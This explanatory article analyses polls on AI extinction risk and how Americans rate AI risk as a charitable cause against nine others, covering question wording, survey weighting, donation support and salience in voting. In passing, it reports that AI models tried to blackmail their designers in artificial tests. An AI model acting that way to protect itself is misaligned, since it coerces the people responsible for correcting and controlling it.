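# Public opinion on AI risk as a cause, and what it means for donations and political support

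## What polls about AI risk measure

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes very large harm, up to human extinction. The term also refers to a cause that donors can support. Pollsters have asked Americans about both the danger and the cause. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that closed on October 5, 2026, 62% of registered US voters said that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. But AI risk ranked low as a cause in Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, a repeated survey of US adults on causes, giving, effective altruism and AI that began in the summer of 2024. In the second wave, in early 2025, respondents rated how far they approved of donors giving to each of ten causes, and AI risk tied with nuclear weapons for last place.

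Timing explains little of this, because about the same share of voters held the belief in August 2025, only a few months after the donation question was asked. Respondents also mildly approved of the donations, rating them 1.1 on average on a scale from -3 to +3. The two questions measure different things, which explains most of the puzzle. A person can think a danger is real without thinking that a charity should get money for it, but people arguing about "public opinion on AI risk" often treat evidence of one as evidence of the other.

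### The cause and its donors

A cause area is a broad problem to which donors direct money. The ten in Pulse are cancer research, mental health, civil rights, climate change, nuclear weapons, global health and development, pandemic preparedness, farmed animal welfare, AI risk and existential risk. The last two overlap. Existential risk is the risk, from any source, of human extinction or an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, so it includes risks from nuclear war and engineered pandemics. AI risk covers only dangers from AI, but it includes catastrophes that humanity would survive. A respondent who fears extinction by AI could count that fear under either one.

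AI risk owes much of its standing as a cause to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2024 that 12% of US adults would claim to have heard of effective altruism, but that only 1–2% could explain it even loosely. About 8% would claim to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had invented, so what people tell pollsters they know about an unfamiliar subject may be unreliable.

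Coefficient Giving, a large foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, paid for the first wave of Pulse. It says it funds work on AI risk because theoretical arguments for catastrophic risk convinced it long ago and evidence now increasingly supports them. Its examples include GPT-5, which reached the "High" level on OpenAI's internal scale for biological and chemical misuse, and models that tried to blackmail their designers in artificial tests. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* argues that philanthropists must fill a gap because companies are racing to build these systems without due caution and governments lack the resources and expertise to restrain them.

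The money pays more for research and people than for things a donor could see. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes funders' support for technical work on making AI systems robust, secure and intelligible, and for fellowships, conferences and training for young researchers. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, funders put more into policy, such as independent audits and export controls. Donors have trouble telling whether any of this works. An environmental charity can track carbon dioxide or water quality, but extinction can happen at most once, and a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a grant prevented one.

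### Five measures

Take an imagined respondent, a retired teacher in Ohio called Ruth, and put five questions to her.

| What the question measures | Sample question | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Could AI get out of control and threaten humankind? | Yes |
| Importance | How important is AI risk, out of 10? | 8 |
| Approval of donations | Do you support or oppose donors giving money to it, from -3 to +3? | +1 |
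| Actual giving | Did you give to an organisation working on it in the past year? | No. She gave $200 to a children's hospital |
| Weight in voting | Which two issues matter most to your vote? | The cost of living and health care |

Ruth is consistent. She may think that Congress should deal with the danger, or that no charity could. Perhaps no one has ever asked her for money.

Of the things polls about AI risk measure, belief varies most with question wording. In August 2025, 58% of respondents feared that "AI could risk the future of humankind" and 20% disagreed, Government Technology reported. In the same month's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 67% expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people could not ultimately control. That statement doesn't mention catastrophe, and Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) lists it beside job losses. When an ABC News/Washington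 Post/Ipsos poll asked about human extinction in October 2026, only 33% of adults saw a "high risk", according to *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* from The Pulse of NH (a New Hampshire news outlet unconnected with the Pulse survey).

Two polls from the same firm in the same month differ by 29 points, 62% against 33%. One covered registered voters and the other all adults, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. The word "could" probably explains much of the difference. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a hundred can agree that AI could threaten humankind and still deny that the risk is high.

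Importance ratings have a different weakness, because they don't make respondents choose between causes. Rethink Priorities asked people to rate each cause separately, so anyone could give every cause the top score. In 2024 the average ratings for essentially all the causes were much closer to "extremely important" than to "not at all important". The order of the causes is therefore more informative than any one score.

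Approving of donations also requires no sacrifice from respondents, since the question concerns other people's money. But the question captures more than how important people think a problem is. Respondents in 2024 thought nuclear weapons were an important problem but gave relatively weak support to donations for it, and Rethink Priorities suggests that they saw little chance of a donation doing any good. The same could be true of AI risk. This is hard to check because Rethink Priorities asked a random 40% of respondents about importance and the other 60% about donations, so only a cause's average scores can be compared, not the same person's answers to both questions.

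Grant records and charity accounts measure donations better than surveys do. In the first wave of Pulse, an estimated 54% of US adults said they had donated to a charity in the past 12 months, but that figure relies on memory and does not show how much went to AI risk. Because the financial records are in dollars, however, a single foundation can outweigh a million individual donors.

Voting depends on salience, meaning how readily an issue comes to mind, or how much it decides a vote, when it competes with other issues. Pollsters usually measure it by making people choose between issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% thought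 extinction was likely and did not name AI, Ruth's position on voting is the normal one among people who expect extinction.

If 27% of voters think extinction from AI is likely, and 25% think so without ranking AI in their top two, then about 2% do both, which is roughly 7% of those who think extinction is likely. About 4% of all voters rank AI in their top two without thinking extinction is likely, which is between 5% and 6% of the remaining 73%. Rounding alone could account for the difference between the two groups. On this evidence, expecting extinction from AI does very little to make a voter rank AI first or second, and most of those who do rank it there have some other reason.

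A poll that lets voters name only two priorities can't show that those who leave out AI don't care about it, because a voter who would have put AI third looks the same in the results as one who never thinks about it. Naming an issue as a priority also doesn't mean a voter will vote based on it.

### From a sample to the country

The respondents in Pulse come from online panels that people choose to join, so they do not represent the population. Poststratification corrects for this by reweighting the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. Suppose graduates are 70% of a sample but 40% of the country, and they rate a cause 8 on average while everyone else rates it 6. The raw average is 7.4. Weighting by the country's proportions gives 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.8.

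Rethink Priorities adjusts for age, sex, income, education, race, party, region and state together. This is harder than adjusting for one trait because many combinations of those traits have few or no members in the final sample of 4,890 people. The researchers therefore begin with a multilevel regression, a statistical model that estimates how each trait is related to the answer and uses data from the rest of the sample to improve the estimates for small groups. They use the model to predict an answer for every combination of traits, then average the predictions, weighting each combination by its share in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. That survey doesn't include party identification, so they estimate it from people's other characteristics.

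Reweighting a sample can correct only for the traits used in the weights. If people who take online surveys are more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age, education and party, the results on AI will be skewed even after reweighting by those three traits. Rethink Priorities accepts the general point and warns that the full uncertainty is greater than its statistical margins of error.

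Probability of superiority deals with a separate problem, that of comparing two causes. It is the chance that one rating is higher than another, where 0.5 means no difference. When the same people rate both causes, the usual formula is

P(A rated above B) + ½ × P(A and B rated equal).

Suppose that 60 of 100 people rate cause A higher than cause B, 30 rate them equal and 10 rate B higher. Half of the ties count for A, so the result is (60 + 15) / 100 = 0.75. Counting only the people who rate A higher would instead give 0.60, and leaving out the ties would give 60/70, or about 0.86.

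Rethink Priorities does not state in its notes which rule it used for ties. It reads 0.5 as "no difference", which rules out the simple count, because an even match with 35 people on each side and 30 ties would then score 0.35. Yet it also treats its values as shares of the population, writing that around 75% of US adults would rate cancer research as more important than farmed animal welfare. If it split the ties, that percentage is too high. In the worked case, a value of 0.75 corresponds to only 60 people in 100 who prefer A, and ties must be common when people answer on short scales. The figure is safer to read as a score than as a share of people. The score also ignores the size of each preference, so nine against eight counts as much as ten against two.

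### The claim about scepticism

AI-safety work is research and policy work meant to reduce AI risk. The claim that public scepticism limits its funding and its political support needs three premises:

1. The public doubts AI risk or ranks it low.
2. People give and vote according to such views.
3. AI-safety work depends on broad giving or broad votes.

Scepticism about AI risk can mean doubt that the risk is real, near, solvable or worth priority, or distrust of the people who warn of it. Ruth is sure the danger is real but puts other things first, so a campaign to convince her that AI is dangerous would tell her what she already believes. The 62% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll suggests that many people are like her, although it doesn't show how likely they think the danger is.

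Evidence is needed to establish whether people act on their views about AI risk. The Argument's poll suggests that expecting human extinction barely changes which issues voters put first. If so, a change in what voters believe about the risk may not change how they vote. The poll doesn't show whether people who rate AI risk as important donate more to the cause.

Work on AI risk relies on a small number of wealthy donors, according to Campos and Schiff, who put Open Philanthropy's grants to the field at $330 million by 2023. A foundation like this can keep giving whatever the public thinks of it. But Campos and Schiff still consider the narrow base a weakness because it leaves the work vulnerable if something happens to a few donors. They give the example of Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective-altruist donor whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. They also argue that without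 broad support few people will protest or call their representatives, and that AI risk has long been less salient to the public than climate change or animal welfare.

Animal welfare suggests that a cause can get low ratings without being politically weak. In the first wave of Pulse, US adults rated farmed animal welfare below every other cause in importance, yet Campos and Schiff cite animal welfare as a movement whose size AI safety has not matched. A movement can grow from a committed minority while the average respondent stays lukewarm, and an average rating is a poor guide to the size of that minority.

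## How many people think advanced AI is dangerous

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, 46% of the 20,810 adults in a poll by the research firm YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Far fewer people considered AI the most likely cause of extinction. When Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults that same month to choose the most likely cause from a short list, an estimated 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Climate change, asteroids and pandemics also ranked ahead of AI.

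The format of the questions accounts for much of the contrast. Someone who can choose only one cause has to leave out the second most likely, however likely it seems. Ruth, the imagined teacher, might put the chance of extinction through nuclear war at 12% and through AI at 10%. She would choose nuclear war, and the results would not show her fear of AI. When YouGov had Americans rate each cause separately in 2023, 44% called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 70% said the same of nuclear weapons. Nuclear war led AI by more than ten to one when people could choose only one cause, but by only about 1.6 to one when they rated every cause. The result fell in between in a British YouGov poll that year, which let people choose up to three causes. About 17% chose AI, according to Rethink Priorities.

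Answers also depend on the time frame. YouGov gave none when it asked how likely extinction was, so a respondent could have been thinking of the distant future. Rethink Priorities specified time frames in its April poll, and estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. Rethink Priorities also criticised the word "concerned" in YouGov's other question. People who say they are "concerned" about extinction may mean that it seems likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. Almost everyone thinks extinction would be terrible, so some people who think it unlikely will still say they are concerned.

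Some people may also hide their views because predicting the end of the world can sound unhinged and dismissing the idea can sound naive. To check for this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%, above the 9% who said they believed it themselves. The gap could mean that some respondents hid their own belief but attributed it to others, or that they overestimated how afraid other people were. The poll results can't show which explanation is right.

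### Small probabilities and high priorities

In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked US adults whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. This statement came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and many prominent AI researchers and executives had signed it. An estimated 59% of US adults agreed and 26% disagreed.

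The same poll asked 2,407 adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was about 15% and the average was 26%. These figures differ because many people answered close to zero while others gave much higher numbers. Because a journalist could present any of these figures as the typical American's view, Rethink Priorities recommends showing the full range of answers and how common each one was.

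These estimates also help explain why 59% agreed with a statement about extinction when so few had called AI the most likely cause of it. People can want governments to deal with both AI and nuclear weapons without believing that AI is the more dangerous. A 15% chance of extinction this century would be a strong reason to make prevention a priority, and many people would think the same of a 1% chance.

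The percentages are rough, though. Rethink Priorities doubts that respondents firmly grasp what different probabilities imply, and expects their answers to shift with the wording and the options on offer. About 87% of adults think extinction by AI is at least minimally possible, and the other 13% would put the chance at exactly zero.

### Worry in daily life

People can think an AI catastrophe is possible without thinking about it often. Rethink Priorities has asked several times how much people worry in their daily lives about AI's effects on themselves and society. In April 2023, an estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all. That estimate fell to 56% in the second wave of Pulse, which surveyed about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025. The other 44% worried at least a fair amount. The share who didn't worry at all fell from 27% to 19% over the same period.

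Most of the increase came before the summer of 2024. The probability of superiority is 0.59 when early 2025 is compared with April 2023, but only 0.51 when it is compared with the first wave of Pulse, in July to September 2024. Rethink Priorities counts each tie as half, according to the June 2023 report, so the person from 2025 was more worried in fewer than 59% of the comparisons with 2023.

Concern about extinction seems to have fallen while general worry about AI rose. When YouGov (2023) repeated its question in November 2023, 43% were concerned that AI would end the human race, down from 46% in April. In a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults, the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

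Everyday worry about AI is probably mostly about harms other than extinction. In the April 2023 poll, worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to do net harm than with expecting it to cause extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that losing a job is easier to picture than the end of humanity, and that people may feel more able to do something about job loss.

People also think AI is more dangerous to society than to themselves. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1% considered it that risky for themselves (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*). The survey introduced AI with examples such as self-driving cars and music recommendations, so these answers cover ordinary technology as well as advanced AI. Still, people can easily acknowledge a danger in a survey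 and forget it afterwards if it seems to threaten society more than themselves.

Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't explain the fear of extinction. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned. An online panel with too many heavy users of AI will therefore probably overstate how many Americans fear extinction.

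### Concern about many harms at once

The second wave of Pulse also asked 2,818 respondents to rate several stances on AI from -3 to +3. Concern about ethical problems such as biased algorithms and privacy violations had the highest average, 1.4. The statement that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2. Prioritising ethical problems over more speculative harms averaged 1.0, and accelerating AI to gain its benefits averaged -0.3.

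Some advocates who work on AI ethics and some who work on existential risk have treated each other as rivals, but the public doesn't seem to be divided in the same way. In Rethink Priorities' survey, people who wanted to put ethics before speculative harms were more likely to agree that AI is a severe danger. Rethink Priorities suspects that both answers reflect a broad tendency to be concerned about AI. Half of the respondents saw the ethics statement without any comparison to speculative harms. They agreed with it more, and their answers correlated more strongly with their answers about significant danger, which suggests that many people didn't want to choose between the two concerns.

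The results can't be mainly due to respondents who agree with almost any survey statement. That habit would raise agreement with all the statements together, but people who agreed with any of the risk statements were less likely to favour acceleration, as were people who worried more about AI.

If all these answers reflect a general unease about AI, the average of 1.2 for "significant danger" is weaker evidence of a settled view about catastrophe than it looks. Some respondents may have been thinking about deepfakes or their jobs. They might support many kinds of restraint on AI, but their answers don't show that they have all considered and accepted the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

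### The position in late 2026

Polls from September and October 2026 show the same wide range of concerns. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, conducted from October 9 to 13, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% of greater economic inequality, The Pulse of NH reported. Human extinction came last, but 33% still saw a high risk of it.

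Americans worry more about people using AI to cause harm than about AI causing harm on its own. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adults had to choose between the two: 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted September 16 to 18, respondents could report both worries. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. One reason may be that many people don't think AI can act independently. In the October 2025 survey by Eom and colleagues, 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that systems such as ChatGPT "can only do what humans tell them to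 do".

AI risk as a cause includes misuse as well as loss of control. A terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen could do very large harm even if the AI followed every instruction. A poll that covers only AI "getting out of control" therefore leaves out misuse, which may be the danger people find easiest to believe.

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% also said that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Someone can think AI is developing too fast purely because of its effect on jobs, so the 64% figure does not measure belief in AI risk.

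### How wording moves the figure

Polls on catastrophe itself have produced figures from 4% to 73%.

| What respondents said | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, published September 2026 |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% | Politico/Public First, September 2026 |
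| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% | Reuters/Ipsos, registered voters, October 2026 |
| There is a high risk of human extinction | 33% | ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 |
| Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | The Argument, registered voters, May–June 2026 |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | Politico/Public First, September 2026 |
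| AI is the single likeliest cause of human extinction | 4% | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 |

The Politico poll is the most useful of these because it offered several levels of risk in one question. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults from September 13 to 15. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together these groups make up 63%, almost exactly the share of voters in the Reuters/Ipsos poll who said AI "could" threaten humankind. The top two groups make up 37%, close to the 33% who saw a "high risk" in the ABC poll.

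So responses to one question from a single sample come close to both of the figures that seemed to conflict. The gap between 62% and 33% depends mostly on which threshold the pollster uses. About six in ten Americans think the danger is real enough to take seriously, and roughly a third think it is high. Either number is fair to report if the threshold is included.

News reports often leave out the words "at least" when they describe how many people see a given level of risk. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) summarised the Politico result as "about two-thirds" warning of "moderate risk", but 26% chose "moderate" and 37% chose something worse.

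Quinnipiac's 73% is the highest figure in the table, and its question has the mildest wording. Respondents only had to be "somewhat concerned" that future systems "could potentially" threaten survival. Firmer wording lowers the figure sharply, even when the danger is broader. In another 2026 poll, YouGov asked about the possibility that a technology would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. That category includes AI, so YouGov's figure should be at least as high as Quinnipiac's if the two questions measured the same thing. YouGov asked before the September warnings about AI, but the 32-point gap probably owes more to the difference between YouGov's "will cause" and Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten".

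Adding a condition to a survey question can also raise agreement. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reported that half of Americans consider "significant harm to humanity" very likely if developers build advanced AI "without proper safeguards". People could agree with this even if they expect companies to install those safeguards, or if they take "significant harm" to mean mass unemployment. The result supports the view that Americans want safeguards, but it doesn't show how many expect a catastrophe.

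The 4% comes from a different kind of question, one that measures how AI ranks against other dangers. People could come to see AI as more dangerous without changing the figure, as long as they still thought nuclear war was more dangerous. The figure is also more than three years old, so it is a poor guide to opinion in 2026.

### Whether the events of 2026 changed belief

By September 2026, rogue AI agents were in the news. The Blaze reported that current and former employees of Anthropic, a leading AI company, had warned that AI could kill everyone, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. Answers to similar poll questions asked before and after these events changed little.

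In May 2023, 61% of Americans already believed AI could threaten civilisation, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Star's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Later Ipsos polls, which used slightly different wording, found 58% in August 2025 and 62% in October 2026. The 2026 poll covered registered voters, while the earlier ones covered a wider public, so differences of one to four points mean little.

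Views of AI in general did worsen, but before the warnings. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. In September, after the warnings, the figure was 53%. Opinion on the pace of development also held steady. In an Economist/YouGov poll at the start of June, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026), compared with 64% in the later AP-NORC poll.

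Steady totals can hide changes within groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Young people's views may have changed too. In June 2023, adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the extinction statement, and in early 2025 the oldest Americans agreed most with the risk statements in Pulse. But in October 2026, people under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society, at 65%, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. These questions differ too much to prove a reversal, and they provide no evidence linking the change to the events of 2026.

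A question about what AI "could" do is also badly suited to detecting the effect of alarming news, because someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% in June and 20% in October would answer "yes" both times. The figure could therefore stay at about 60% even if people came to think the danger much more likely. Repeating the June 2023 question, which asked for a percentage, would be a better test. The polls rule out that large numbers of people who had thought AI harmless suddenly changed their minds, but people who were already uneasy may have become much more so.

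### Belief in other countries

Similar shares of people see a danger in the United States, Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France, where Public First put the Politico questions to more than 2,000 people per country. Between 55% and 65% in every country saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a report in Ukrainian. Between 22% and 33% thought the risk was very low or didn't exist. Americans were more likely to think destruction almost certain, at 17% compared with an average of 12% across the six countries.

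People can fear AI in this way and still be optimistic about it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites Ipsos surveys in which the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France between 2022 and 2025. Unless opinion of AI fell sharply in both countries within a year, many Germans and French people must think both that AI is useful on balance and that it might destroy humanity.

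Britain has the best evidence on whether people think of AI as an extinction risk without being prompted. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 58% of the public would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% pandemics. Only 9% would name AI, slightly fewer than would name natural disasters. Smaller studies by the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, using the same approach found that about 7% of people named AI in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

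The 9% who named AI in the 2024 survey is about half the 17% who chose it from YouGov's list in 2023. Most people in the 2024 survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two, which should have made the 2024 share higher for every danger. That may be why climate change scored 58% in 2024 and 38% in YouGov's survey, but AI's share was lower. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of extinction by AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but fear looking silly.

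Other British polls fit the first reason better. YouGov surveyed 1,287 UK adults and found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, so people can't be very embarrassed to admit the fear, at least once a pollster has raised it. But when YouGov asked Britons in autumn 2023 what first came to mind about AI, only 18% chose risks to humanity's survival, according to its *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*. Half thought first of everyday life, such as jobs and society. The British government was hosting an international summit on AI safety the same week, and the news was full of warnings about extinction.

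## How AI risk ranks among charitable causes

The British respondents had to think of AI for themselves, whereas in Pulse, Rethink Priorities names ten causes, describes each one briefly and asks respondents to rate it. The Pulse results therefore show how people rate AI risk against other causes after being told about it, as they would be in a fundraising letter.

Rethink Priorities kept the answers of 4,890 of the 8,034 people who began the first wave of the survey. It dropped probable bots, duplicates, and people who quit early, failed attention checks, or repeatedly claimed to recognise things the researchers had invented. Respondents didn't learn the survey's subject until they had started, so people with a special interest in charity had no extra reason to join.

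In the second wave, Rethink Priorities asked 2,773 adults how important each cause was and a separate group of 2,835 how much they supported donations to it. No one answered both questions, so respondents could not support donations just to be consistent with an earlier importance rating.

The two questions also differ in scope. The importance question first mentioned the choices of governments, companies, individuals and charities, then asked which issues were the most important to tackle in the world. The donation question was only about charitable donors.

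The table gives the averages for early 2025. A range means that the cause came somewhere between the two figures.

| Cause | Importance (out of 10) | Donation support (-3 to +3) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer research | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Mental health | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| Civil rights | 8.3 | 1.1 to 2.2 |
| Nuclear weapons | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| Global health and development | 7.4 to 8.3 | 1.1 to 2.2 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 7.4 to 8.3 | 1.1 to 2.2 |
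| Existential risk | 7.4 to 8.3 | 1.1 to 2.2 |
| AI risk | 7.4 to 8.3 | 1.1 |
| Climate change | 7.4 | 1.1 to 2.2 |
| Farmed animal welfare | 7.4 | 1.1 to 2.2 |

Global health and development ranked fifth in importance. AI risk, pandemic preparedness and existential risk took the next three places, ahead of only climate change and farmed animal welfare. The gap in importance between the top and bottom causes was just 1.5 points, and Jacomassi concludes in *Which charitable causes do U.S. adults care most about?* that the public dismissed none of them outright. Still, average support for donations to cancer research was more than twice as far above neutral as average support for donations to AI risk.

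Many respondents will have seen a friend or relative go through cancer or mental illness, and the example Rethink Priorities gave for mental health mentioned better access to care in the United States. Most of the other causes help strangers, animals or the possible victims of a disaster that hasn't happened. Even global health, one of the best-rated causes among those that effective altruists promote, ranked well below cancer research for donations in 2024, with a probability of superiority of about 0.69 in favour of cancer research. Causes remote from respondents' own lives tend to do worse than cancer research, so AI risk's low place need not reflect any particular doubt about AI.

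The ranking is compatible with the case that effective altruists make for AI risk. They argue that cancer research is less neglected, so another dollar may achieve less there than in a field with few donors. Someone who agrees with the public that cancer matters more could therefore still give their next $100 to an AI-safety group. But few respondents seem to have reasoned this way. If they had, well-funded causes such as cancer research would have ranked lower on donations than on importance, and cancer research came first on both.

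### AI risk and farmed animal welfare

Farmed animal welfare ranks below AI risk in importance, but it had slightly more donation support when Rethink Priorities compared the causes in pairs in 2024. It had about as much support as climate change and nuclear weapons. The order had hardly changed by 2025.

Ruth would fit this pattern if she rated farmed animals 7 for importance, one point below AI risk, but rated donations to them +2 instead of +1. She has a rough idea of what an animal charity does with its money, but no idea what an AI-safety researcher does. About a quarter of US adults said in an AP-NORC poll that they had donated to animal care groups in the past year, according to The Independent's *Most US adults give to charity. Here's where they donated*. One donor interviewed for the article gives to pet rescue, which doesn't address factory farming, but even donating to a dog shelter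 makes people familiar with the idea of paying a charity to look after animals.

People may also think that governments should deal with AI. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that most of the 1,277 adults in a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll said federal officials should play a major role in setting safety standards. Someone with that view has reason to rate AI risk as important but less reason to want charities to fund it. The Pulse ratings can't separate this explanation from unfamiliarity.

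Democrats rated farmed animal welfare noticeably higher than Republicans did, while the two parties rated AI risk about the same. AI risk's lead over farmed animal welfare in importance is therefore probably larger among Republicans, and the two causes may be close among Democrats.

Support for helping farmed animals also depends on what respondents think it involves. In a separate test on about 1,400 US adults, Rethink Priorities wrote a moderate and a more controversial description of each of eight causes. Respondents saw one of the two at random, without the cause's name, and rated how much they liked a movement that promotes giving resources to it. They fairly liked the moderate description of farmed animal welfare, "Reducing the suffering of animals in factory farms and promoting alternatives". The more controversial one, which mentioned "ending factory farming and campaigning against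 the consumption of animal products", was among the least popular of all the descriptions.

For AI risk, the moderate version was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation". The controversial version said that AI "could threaten the extinction of humanity". More controversial wording generally lowered ratings, but Rethink Priorities identified farmed animals and digital sentience (the possible consciousness of AI systems) as the causes where it made a large difference. The wording made no clear difference for climate change or pandemic preparedness.

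Pulse used different descriptions, which Rethink Priorities meant to be simple and uncontroversial. Farmed animal welfare therefore probably scored close to its better result, and a charity that campaigns against eating meat can't assume that the same people would approve of donations to it. Farmed animal welfare led AI risk in donation support so narrowly that a change of wording might reverse their order.

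### Nuclear weapons and the use of a donation

Nuclear weapons scored 8.3 for importance, the same as civil rights, but only 1.1 for donations, the same as AI risk. Between cancer research and mental health, importance falls by 0.3 and donation support by 0.2. If donation support kept falling at that rate, a cause rated 8.3 for importance would score roughly 2.0 for donations. Nuclear weapons scored about 0.9 below that, a shortfall equal to most of the gap between the best-supported and worst-supported causes.

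Rethink Priorities had earlier suggested that donations seem futile to people. After the second wave, it added that people may not know of any donation opportunities that could make a difference. Jacomassi thinks this lack of awareness is more likely than opposition to the cause. Both explanations are conjecture, and Pulse can't confirm either because neither of the two ratings measures what respondents expect a donation to achieve.

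The two explanations have different implications for fundraisers. People who have never heard of a charity working on nuclear risk might change their minds if told of one, and Rethink Priorities notes that philanthropic advisers such as Founders Pledge are looking for effective ways to reduce the danger. But naming a charity would probably not persuade someone who believes that only presidents and generals can prevent a nuclear war.

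AI risk's donation score of 1.1 seems to be low mostly for the same reasons that its importance rating is low. Rethink Priorities found that importance and donation support matched closely for every cause except nuclear weapons. AI risk had a lower importance rating than nuclear weapons, so its low donation score is less surprising. Existential risk is at least as abstract, and its donation support also matched its importance rating. The feeling that a donation would be useless may still reduce support for AI risk a little, since a few companies and governments control the technology and an ordinary donor has no obvious way to influence them. That would fit the comparison with farmed animals.

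An experiment on farmed animal welfare gives some idea of what happens when a charity tells people that their money would be useful. Rethink Priorities ran it in the second wave of Pulse with FarmKind, an organisation that promotes giving to farmed animal charities (Jamie Elsey and David Moss, 2026, *Should farmed animal donation appeals de-emphasize diet change?*). One message stressed how much good $25 a month could do at the most effective of these charities (Rethink Priorities, *Should animal advocates de-emphasize diet change in donation appeals?*). Another made a similar case and added that readers didn't need to change their diet.

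According to a summary of Rethink Priorities' *Should farmed animal donation appeals de-emphasize diet change*, both messages modestly raised people's belief that a donation would have an impact, but neither reliably led more people to ask for further information. Asking for information is a rough substitute for giving, and one short message is a weak intervention. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that people will act as soon as they learn that a donation can help. If doubt about whether donations help were the main obstacle, reducing it should have led to at least some more requests.

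### Party differences and change over time

Democrats rated most causes higher than Republicans did. The gap was widest on climate change, which Democrats rated 8.7 for importance in 2024 and Republicans 5.8. That 2.9-point gap is almost twice the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated causes on the national list. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave cancer research average ratings between 8.9 and 9.0. Rethink Priorities found that party differences on AI risk looked more like those on cancer research than those on climate change.

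Climate change and AI risk can have similar national average ratings but very different supporters. Democrats put climate change near the top and Republicans put it far down, which averages out to a rating similar to the moderately high one that both parties give AI risk. Republicans must therefore have rated AI risk well above climate change, and Democrats probably rated it below.

A charity may still prefer a cause with divided support, like climate change, because it raises money from the people who care most and loses little when someone who would never have donated goes from lukewarm to hostile. A politician who needs votes from both parties has more reason to prefer a cause like AI risk, which the two parties rate similarly.

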